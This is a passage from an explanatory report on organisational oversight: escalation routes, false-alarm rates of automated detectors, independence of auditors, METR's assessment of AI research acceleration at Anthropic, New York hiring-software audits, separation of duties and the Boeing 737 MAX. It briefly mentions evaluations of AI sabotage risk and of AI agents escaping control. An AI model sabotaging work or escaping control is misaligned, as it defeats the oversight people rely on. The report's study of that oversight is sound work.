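Score thresholds miss some of the deterioration that people notice. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the Martha's Rule calls about acute deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases (81%) the score was too low to trigger escalation, yet 1,248 of them led to a transfer or another change in treatment. In the other 439 the score was already high enough to trigger escalation, but somebody still felt the need to call. NHS England warns against using the data to compare the two methods statistically, and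 the data leave out patients whom the score identified without any call. They do support keeping a way for people to raise concerns alongside the automatic trigger.

The opposite difficulty is too many alarms. Suppose an automated system carries out 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are faulty. A detector catches 95% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. On an average day:

- Real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
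- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8
- Total: about 209

Only about one alarm in 22 is real, although the detector sounds accurate. Faults are so rare that a small error rate among the sound actions produces far more alarms than the faults do. If π is the share of actions that are faulty, s the share of faults the detector catches and f the share of sound actions it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

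πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Suppose each alarm takes ten minutes to check. Checking the day's 209 alarms then takes about 35 hours, or five people working seven hours each. A single reviewer can check 42 alarms a day and finds about two of the ten faults. The backlog grows by 167 alarms a day and reaches 1,000 on the sixth day, when a promise to answer within a day is meaningless. The reviewer could instead spend two minutes on each alarm, which is little better than nominal approval, or leave most of them unread, as Knight Capital's staff did with their warnings.

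The firm can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or add a second check. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. The figures below are based on an assumed strict setting that catches 70% of faults and flags 0.2% of sound actions. The second check runs only on actions the first detector has flagged, and keeps 95% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Faults reaching a reviewer | False alarms | Daily review time |
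|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9.5 | 200 | 35 hours |
| Strict threshold | 7 | 20 | 4.5 hours |
| Original threshold with a second check | 9 | 20 | 5 hours |

With one reviewer, the strict threshold is much better than the original because the reviewer gets to seven faults instead of two. With five reviewers, the original threshold catches another 2.5 faults a day for about 30 more hours of work, or 12 hours per extra fault. If an hour of review costs €40, each extra fault costs nearly €490 to find. That is far too much to spend on a €50 refund but very little to spend on a deleted customer database, so the threshold should depend on the size of the harm.

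The second check looks best, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. At the retailer, a detector might flag unusual refunds and a second program might look for a customer's signature on delivery. If both programs had relied on the carrier's status code, both would have been wrong.

In the commentary *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026), the chief executive of a technology company, argues that attention is scarcer than information and that people need to be involved in some decisions, "not just notified". The calculation supports this. An automatic alarm escalates a concern only when a named person has time to answer it, so the firm should set the alarm's threshold and its staffing together.

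### Where concerns get lost

A concern can be weakened as it is passed up to senior managers. During Columbia's flight, a slide from Boeing's engineers summarised their analysis of the foam strike. Its title made the test data seem reassuring, while small print near the bottom noted that the foam was about 640 times the volume of the pieces used in the tests. The Columbia board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it was about a threat to the crew's lives. This can happen without anyone meaning to mislead, because each person who shortens a warning may drop a doubt or choose a milder word, much as Hill suggests happens to briefings. It helps to send the original message with every summary and to let the person who raised the concern correct the summary, as happens with NASA's joint statement.

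The receiver may also share the incentives of the person in charge. Thiokol's managers were separate from Marshall's, but they wanted to keep Marshall as a customer. At the retailer, a chief risk officer whose bonus depended on quick refunds would be a poor judge of the clerk's question, even if the officer did not report to the person in charge. HEFMA's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) reports that a review of maternity care in Nottingham, published in June 2026, found a culture of silencing junior staff and parents. The government responded by extending Martha's Rule to maternity wards, so that parents can call on an independent team. Even an independent warning can be ignored, as legal advice was in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme.

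Managers can also mistake silence for consent. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how a Marshall manager asked at the end of the conference call whether anyone disagreed. Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, but they had just watched their own managers overrule them, and nobody spoke. Asking each person by name makes silence harder to misread, and legal protection for whistleblowers removes some of the risk of speaking. If the person who receives a concern doesn't answer by the deadline, it should move up a level automatically, and any irreversible action should stop until someone replies.

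### Does open escalation undermine managers?

A manager might object that nobody can run a department if every decision is open to appeal. Staff could use escalation to reopen arguments they had lost, and senior people would spend their time on matters that others understand better. Some managers might leave every difficult decision to their superiors, a habit McKinsey complains about.

Experience with Martha's Rule partly answers this. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, and in March 2026 they received 1,180 calls under the rule, fewer than one per thousand admissions. Healthcare Today reports that seven hospital trusts that tried the rule in emergency departments received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. These rates might rise if more people knew about the rule.

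There are also signs of strain. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care nurse describes a similar local service that received five to ten calls a month for years. As the national rule became better known, more people called about waiting times and complaints. The nurse still values the rule but wants clearer expectations and a separate route for other problems. An organisation can also ask people to speak to the person in charge first, as Martha's Rule does, and decline to hear the same question again unless there are new facts.

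The manager still decides in ordinary cases, and that decision stands unless the receiver changes it. A manager whose decision is upheld by an independent reviewer may find the next disagreement easier. The manager does lose the ability to suppress a concern, which managers at Marshall had in 1986. The more serious worry is that managers will stop listening to concerns themselves and leave that to the reviewers. *Getting rights right*, an article on the ethics of Martha's Rule, argues that a right to a second opinion does not by itself deal with doctors who are unwilling to reconsider or who disregard their colleagues' concerns. If families have to call for a review every night, the hospital has a problem on its wards that more reviews will not solve.

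## What can auditors see and demand, and why must they not run what they audit?

Escalation works only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to speak up. An auditor can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Internal audit at the imaginary retailer was able to discover that nobody had tested the refund rule because the firm had given it powers beyond reading files.

### The parts of audit authority

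An auditor needs access to records and to the people who made them, and must be able to choose what to look at. Suppose 1% of the 20,000 refunds an agent pays in a year are wrong. If an auditor checks n refunds chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong refund is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 refunds and 95% for 300. If the head of customer service supplies the 300 instead, and the list happens to leave out the one carrier whose data cause the errors, the chance is zero.

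Auditors also have to be independent of the work they audit. They should not have designed, approved or run it, and their pay should not depend on its success.

Auditors must have a reporting line that bypasses the manager they are auditing. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at the US telecoms company WorldCom and reported mainly to its finance director, Scott Sullivan. When her team began to examine how the company recorded its spending, Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee, and within weeks WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. If Sullivan had been the only person she could report to, he could have kept the finding from the board.

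Finally, the manager responsible must accept or dispute each audit finding by a set date, and the board must settle any dispute. Auditors cannot order changes, so their findings have little effect without these duties. A later check must establish whether the manager made the promised change.

### Why auditors should not approve or stop

If internal audit had approved the retailer's refund rule, its auditors would have had to report their own failure to ask for a test. Some auditors would do that, but others would defend their decision, and the board would have no other source to check their report against.

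The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the US energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and also advised on the partnerships that Enron used to hide losses and debts. The Powers Report (2002), by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of deals involving these partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen then had to judge whether Enron had accounted for the deals correctly. The US Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to those clients.

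Giving auditors the power to stop the system causes a similar problem. Somebody has to review whether each pause came too late or was unnecessary, and an auditor who ordered the pause cannot do that fairly. The power also makes auditors responsible for not acting. An auditor who watched refunds rise on Friday and left the agent running would share responsibility for Saturday's losses, and would have a reason to play down Friday's figures.

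An auditor who discovers harm in progress can phone the duty officer instead of intervening. This takes a few minutes if the officer is really on call. If nobody answers and the harm is serious, the auditor should use any available means to stop the system, then let someone else review the episode. Auditors may also give advice before launch, such as telling the finance controller which tests are missing, as long as the controller makes the decision.

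### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, describes how auditors fit into an organisation in its *Three Lines Model* (2020). The first line provides the product or service and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, and gives the board assurance and advice independent of management. At the retailer, customer service is in the first line and the chief risk officer's staff are in the second.

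The model groups people by their distance from the work, so it leaves open some questions that the five roles separate. For example, it does not specify who may pause a system, and second-line staff may have a veto in one firm but only give advice in another.

Under the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, the board approves the mandate of internal audit, the third line, and the head of internal audit must confirm the function's independence to the board at least once a year. The standards presume that auditors have lost their objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the head of internal audit also runs another function, such as compliance, the board needs another source of assurance about it. If managers accept a risk that the head of internal audit considers too great for the organisation, the head must take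 it to senior management and, if that fails, to the board, but is not responsible for resolving it. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance on bank models, internal audit should similarly judge whether the controls work without repeating the validation.

Banks provided plenty of evidence for critics of the older version, called the three lines of defence. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the money. Arndorfer and Minto argued in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015) that supervisors and external auditors should form a fourth line, partly because the second line often lacked independence and skill.

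The IIA's 2020 revision dropped "defence" and presented the lines as roles that need to coordinate, rather than as separate departments. It allows an organisation to combine the first two lines but requires the third to be independent. These changes address the complaint that each line worked in isolation. They do less about differences in status, because redefining the roles does not ensure that a trader will listen to a risk officer. Combining the first two lines may also blur responsibilities further.

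Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applies the three lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, and risk, legal and similar specialists would form the second. Schuett argues that this could expose risks nobody covers, improve how the company manages other risks, and help the board oversee management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that without internal audit, boards depend on managers' own account of the risks, and that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. The EU's Code of Practice likewise includes an assurance function for developers of the most capable models.

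Schuett's case rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries, since no trial has compared AI companies with and without internal audit. Staffing may be the hardest part of internal audit, because the people who best understand how a company trains its models often work on those models and own its shares.

### What the records must show

An auditor who arrives months later depends on what the organisation recorded at the time. For an automated system, the records have to connect each action to the decision that allowed it. Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action by an AI agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The retailer would need records like these:

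| Question | What the record should contain | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the firm authorise? | The rule in force at the time, with its limits and conditions | Refunds up to €100 if tracking data show no delivery after ten days |
| Who authorised it? | The approver, and the source of their authority | The finance controller, on a proposal from customer service |
| On what basis? | The evidence and tests the approver saw | The proposal, with no test on the carrier's data |
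| What did the system then do? | The data it used, each action and its result, and any override or stop | The carrier's code, the payment, and the pause on Saturday night |

Logs of the system's actions are often the easiest records to get, because software produces them automatically. The reasons for an approval are more easily lost, because a signature does not record what the approver considered.

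The retailer must also save the data as the agent received them. The carrier changed its codes in old records as well as new ones, so an auditor who later looked up a parcel in the carrier's system might find a different code from the one the agent received. The people who run the agent should not be able to edit the log, or an auditor would have to trust the department being audited.

Keeping everything is expensive and can expose customers' personal data. A firm could keep a short record of every refund, and full records of a random sample and of every case where someone overrode the agent.

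### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's unusually broad access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for the work free of charge.

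METR had this access by agreement, not by right. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In its main analysis, scores on a combined index of tests rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

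The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a risk report in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

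Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The report may not have caused the change, because the company had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

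METR's independence had limits too. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, so even an evaluator that takes no fee can depend on a company's goodwill.

### Seeing the evidence and publishing it

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions, and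 could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it.

METR therefore had a broad right to see evidence but a narrow right to publish it. Seeing the evidence lets an auditor reach a sound judgement, but other people need to see it too if they are to check that judgement. Anthropic defended this kind of arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), on the grounds that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company had just given a METR team access similar to an employee's, while keeping the authority to require some redactions.

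The UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title that a case against publication is not a case against confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for the full text by 11 December.

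Byrne's distinction addresses much of Anthropic's stated reason, because a committee that keeps a document confidential does not hand it to competitors. The document could still leak, and the committee may lack the expertise to interpret the evidence. Anthropic's concern about publication is reasonable, since methods that speed up one company's research could speed up everyone's. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic chose what to remove even though it was the company under examination.

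Someone independent could at least review those decisions. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, including Anthropic, and omitted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it pointed out. That assessment was about AI agents escaping control, which may involve fewer trade secrets than the speed of research.

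### New York City's audits of hiring software

METR examined one company closely, with the company's agreement, whereas New York City made audits compulsory for many employers but did little to check whether they took place. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool before using it.

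The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law requires testing and publication of the results, but it sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a poor result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some do not use automated hiring tools. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. An employer with a poor audit result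 has another reason not to publish it, because rejected candidates could cite it in court.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited that work and reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. Candidates may also not know that software scored their applications, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behave.

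The city had required employers to hire auditors, but for two years nobody had seriously audited the enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department largely accepted the comptroller's recommendations for better enforcement.

### Do audits check conduct or paperwork?

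Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave a general explanation for such failures in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its systems for controlling that work. Organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can check, such as policies, forms and signatures. Audits then reassure outsiders but may reveal little about what happens, and scandals tend to lead to demands for more audits.

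In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified the factory under an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but arson does not explain why a certified factory had locked exits.

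A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about the cause. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

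Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particle emissions, whereas independent measurements put the figure at 59%. These audits failed largely because the auditors worked for the factories. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but it does show that auditors who measure conduct can change it. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Power's objection.

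The state auditors also exposed the weakness in New York's enforcement by repeating a check. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) looked beyond the summary of a staff survey and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report's evidence was not enough to show it. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had written a risk report would have missed both problems.

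Power's objection is still a good reason to ask what an auditor physically checked. At the retailer, internal audit could confirm in an afternoon that the refund rule has an approver's signature. It could also choose 300 refunds at random and phone the customers to ask whether their parcels arrived. The calls would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, and some customers would not answer or would lie. But unlike the signature check, the calls could find wrong refunds even if every form is in order.

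## Which roles can one person hold, and which must be kept apart?

Internal auditors stay out of customer service so that they have no reason to hide what customers say. Other combinations of roles do less harm, and a firm that gave every role to a different person would pay for unnecessary separation.

Everyone who works with a system should have the right to escalate a concern, so that right doesn't conflict with any other role. A conflict arises when someone receives concerns about their own work.

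| Pair | Can one person hold both? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and approver | Usually | The owner bears the consequences, so has a reason to choose carefully. If the owner also gains from approval, someone else must be able to refuse |
| Owner and intervention authority | Yes, if someone else can stop the system too | The owner pays for a pause in queues and missed targets |
| Owner and escalation authority | Yes, but someone else must receive concerns about the owner's system | An owner may need to appeal against an approver's decision |
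| Owner and auditor | No | Owners would judge their own conduct |
| Approver and intervention authority | Yes, if someone else can stop the system too | The approver knows the rule well, but has already judged it sound and may be asleep |
| Approver and escalation authority | Yes, but someone else must receive concerns about the approver's decisions | An approver under pressure to agree needs somewhere to go |
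| Approver and auditor | No | Audit has to find bad approvals |
| Intervention and escalation authority | Yes | A pause gains time, and escalation gets someone to deal with the cause |
| Intervention authority and auditor | No, except in an emergency | Somebody has to judge whether each pause was too early, too late or unnecessary |
| Escalation authority and auditor | Yes | Auditors need a route to the board, and can receive concerns if someone else decides them |

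RACI uses the same letter, A, for the owner and the approver. Combining the two roles works well for small decisions, but Fama and Jensen's argument is a reason to separate them when the owner is spending other people's money. At the retailer, customer service looks better when refunds are fast, but the company pays for them, so finance can reject customer service's refund rules.

An owner who is the only person allowed to stop the system has a similar conflict. At the larger retailer, where a fault would cost £20,000 an hour and a pause costs £1,000, the firm gains from a pause once the chance of a fault exceeds 5%. Suppose customer service pays the full cost of a pause but only a quarter of any wrong refunds, because finance writes off the rest. The department then loses £5,000 an hour from a fault, so it gains from a pause only if the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. If the suspected chance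 is 10%, the head of customer service has a financial reason to wait. A duty officer whose pay depends on neither cost can apply the firm's 5% threshold.

### Separation of duties in computer security

Separation of duties is a rule that one person may not hold certain combinations of roles over the same action. Bookkeepers used it long before computers existed. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a version of it in their principles for protecting information. They credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because no one accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

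David Clark and David Wilson made the rule central to business computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mainly keep secrets from people without clearance, while a business mainly needs to prevent fraud and error in its records. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never came. With four people, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which is harder to arrange if the people are chosen at random for each purchase.

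In their model, users can change important data only through certified programs. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. No one who can certify a program or change its entry on the list may run it. Every program must also write to a log that users can add to but not alter. For the retailer, one entry would let the refund agent run the refund program on orders and payments. Neither the engineers who certify that program nor the finance controller, who sets its limits, could use it to pay anyone.

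Static separation bars a person from holding two conflicting roles. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both but not use both in the same transaction. Nash and Poland described a dynamic rule from commercial practice that mechanisms based on the US government's computer security criteria of the time could not enforce alone. They argued that software could apply the rule efficiently.

The retailer needs both static and dynamic separation. Its auditors should never approve refund rules, so static separation suits them, and the firm can enforce it by comparing two lists of names. Its two finance managers could each draft some rules and approve others, as long as neither approves their own. Dynamic separation allows this with only two people, but the system has to record who drafted each rule. A weaker version of dynamic separation, in the US standard for role-based access control, only prevents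 someone from using both roles in one login session, so a manager could draft a rule, log out, log in again and approve it.

The firm must also define "the same transaction". If each refund counts as a new transaction, the person who wrote a faulty rule could review refunds made under it without breaking any restriction. Counting a rule and all its refunds as one transaction is safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

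Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On each aircraft, a single sensor misreported the angle at which the wing met the air, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing employees had approved much of the aircraft on behalf of the company's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

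US law lets the FAA delegate certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees served as "authorized representatives" who judged whether designs met FAA requirements. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than a regulator's staff do. Other countries delegate too, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Under its earlier system, the FAA also relied on company employees, but it appointed them individually and gave each a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed and managed these employees, and its managers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's engineers.

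Boeing was therefore responsible for the design, while its own employees approved it and supplied much of what the FAA knew about it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two managers who ran the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

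The House committee documented four cases in which representatives did not pass important information to the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
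- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the design broke no real requirement.
- In 2017 a representative learned that an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing kept delivering them.

Another representative had asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. These employees had concerns, but those who raised them did so only within Boeing. They had the approver's task but no dependable way to escalate.

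Stopping production was similarly difficult at Boeing's factory. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor, told the 737's general manager that the military would temporarily halt production over safety problems like those he had seen there. By Pierson's account, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. The committee traced the crashes to MCAS rather than factory defects, so a halt might not have prevented them.

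The merger of roles explains only part of what went wrong. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the aircraft's tail more strongly at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent, so enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have solved the whole problem.

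The committee noted that by September 2020 the FAA had not held Boeing accountable for delivering aircraft without the working alert. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors took only one individual to trial, Mark Forkner, who was one of the two pilots and had not approved the redesign. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement, but in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case at their request, after Boeing had agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion.

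In December 2020, Congress changed the system through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and assign advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these individuals' work can face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating work on a safety-critical feature. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still use pay and furlough rankings against employees who act for the FAA.

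The FAA took over issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again, in alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare its own inspections with Boeing's, but the representatives who approve Boeing's designs still work for Boeing.

### The case against separation

Every extra approval takes time. If three managers must approve an amended refund rule in turn and each takes two days, the agent stays off for six days instead of two. At the larger retailer, the four extra days would cost £96,000. The firm must also pay people to learn enough about the system to check it.

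Staff may bypass controls that slow them down. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) describes how the most dedicated workers prop locked doors open and write down long passwords, because they know the work must be done and the danger seems remote. A manager with a colleague's password can propose a rule and approve it under the colleague's name. The log then falsely shows that two people made the decision, which is worse than an accurate record of a single approval.

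Separation can also weaken ownership, because each additional signature adds to the problem of many hands.

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that additional checkers can make a system less safe. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines proposals to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways in which extra guards can backfire:

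- An added part can cause a failure that destroys the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft when the other stops, but each engine also adds a chance of a fire that brings the aircraft down. A new guard may likewise help the attackers.
- Guards may do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- People may take greater risks because they feel protected.

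Guards can themselves be a threat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Norman's example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft fits shirking. More than 100 people reviewed the spacecraft, yet it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the mistake, but the case alone cannot prove it.

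How much shirking matters depends on how quickly each person's effort falls. In an illustration that Sagan used, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional fall is more plausible, with each addition leaving everyone at 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If each of n people catches an attack with probability e, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is

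1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Applied to both sets of assumptions, this gives:

| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition leaves 85% | Each addition leaves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps. The collapse at six comes from subtracting a fixed amount until nothing is left. Bunn points out that there is no public data on the real pattern and suggests collecting some from mock attacks. He adds that a larger group can require two people present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a catastrophe.

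Shared faults may be a greater danger than shirking. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turns Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. In the simulation, insider threats made security fall as the site hired more guards, and shirking made that worse. Overconfidence did not make hiring more guards reduce security, but it left the site more vulnerable to an insider. These results follow from assumed relationships, not from observations of real guards.

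### One owner and several independent checks

A firm can answer much of this criticism by keeping one owner for the whole outcome and giving each checker a different question. At the retailer, the finance controller asks whether the rule worked on past orders, the duty officer asks whether today's refunds look normal, and internal audit asks customers whether their parcels arrived. None of them can assume that a colleague is doing the same work, so they have less reason to shirk. Each also uses different evidence, so one bad data source is less likely to mislead all three. The owner is still accountable if every check passes and customers are harmed.

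This design fails if the checks are independent only on the organisation chart. The FAA was a separate body from Boeing but relied on Boeing's people for much of what it knew. The design can also fail when the information needed is split between people answering different questions. One FAA office knew that MCAS had become more powerful and another decided what pilots should read about it, but neither had all the relevant information.

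A single owner is supposed to cover those gaps, but must understand the system and have no strong reason to ignore a problem. The House committee concluded that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing had also given him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. To fix this, Boeing would have had to change what it rewarded or choose an owner with the time to understand the software, rather than add more checks.

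### What a small organisation can do

Bunn notes that a small group may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Suppose a shop has a director, a bookkeeper and a clerk, and uses software to issue refunds. The director can be accountable for the outcome and approve the rules, and all three can be authorised to pause the software. An outside accountant can do the audit, using statements sent directly by the bank. The clerk also needs someone to approach about the director's decisions, such as a non-executive director or, in a charity, a trustee. Two small firms could review each other's rules for free, if neither depends on the other for business.

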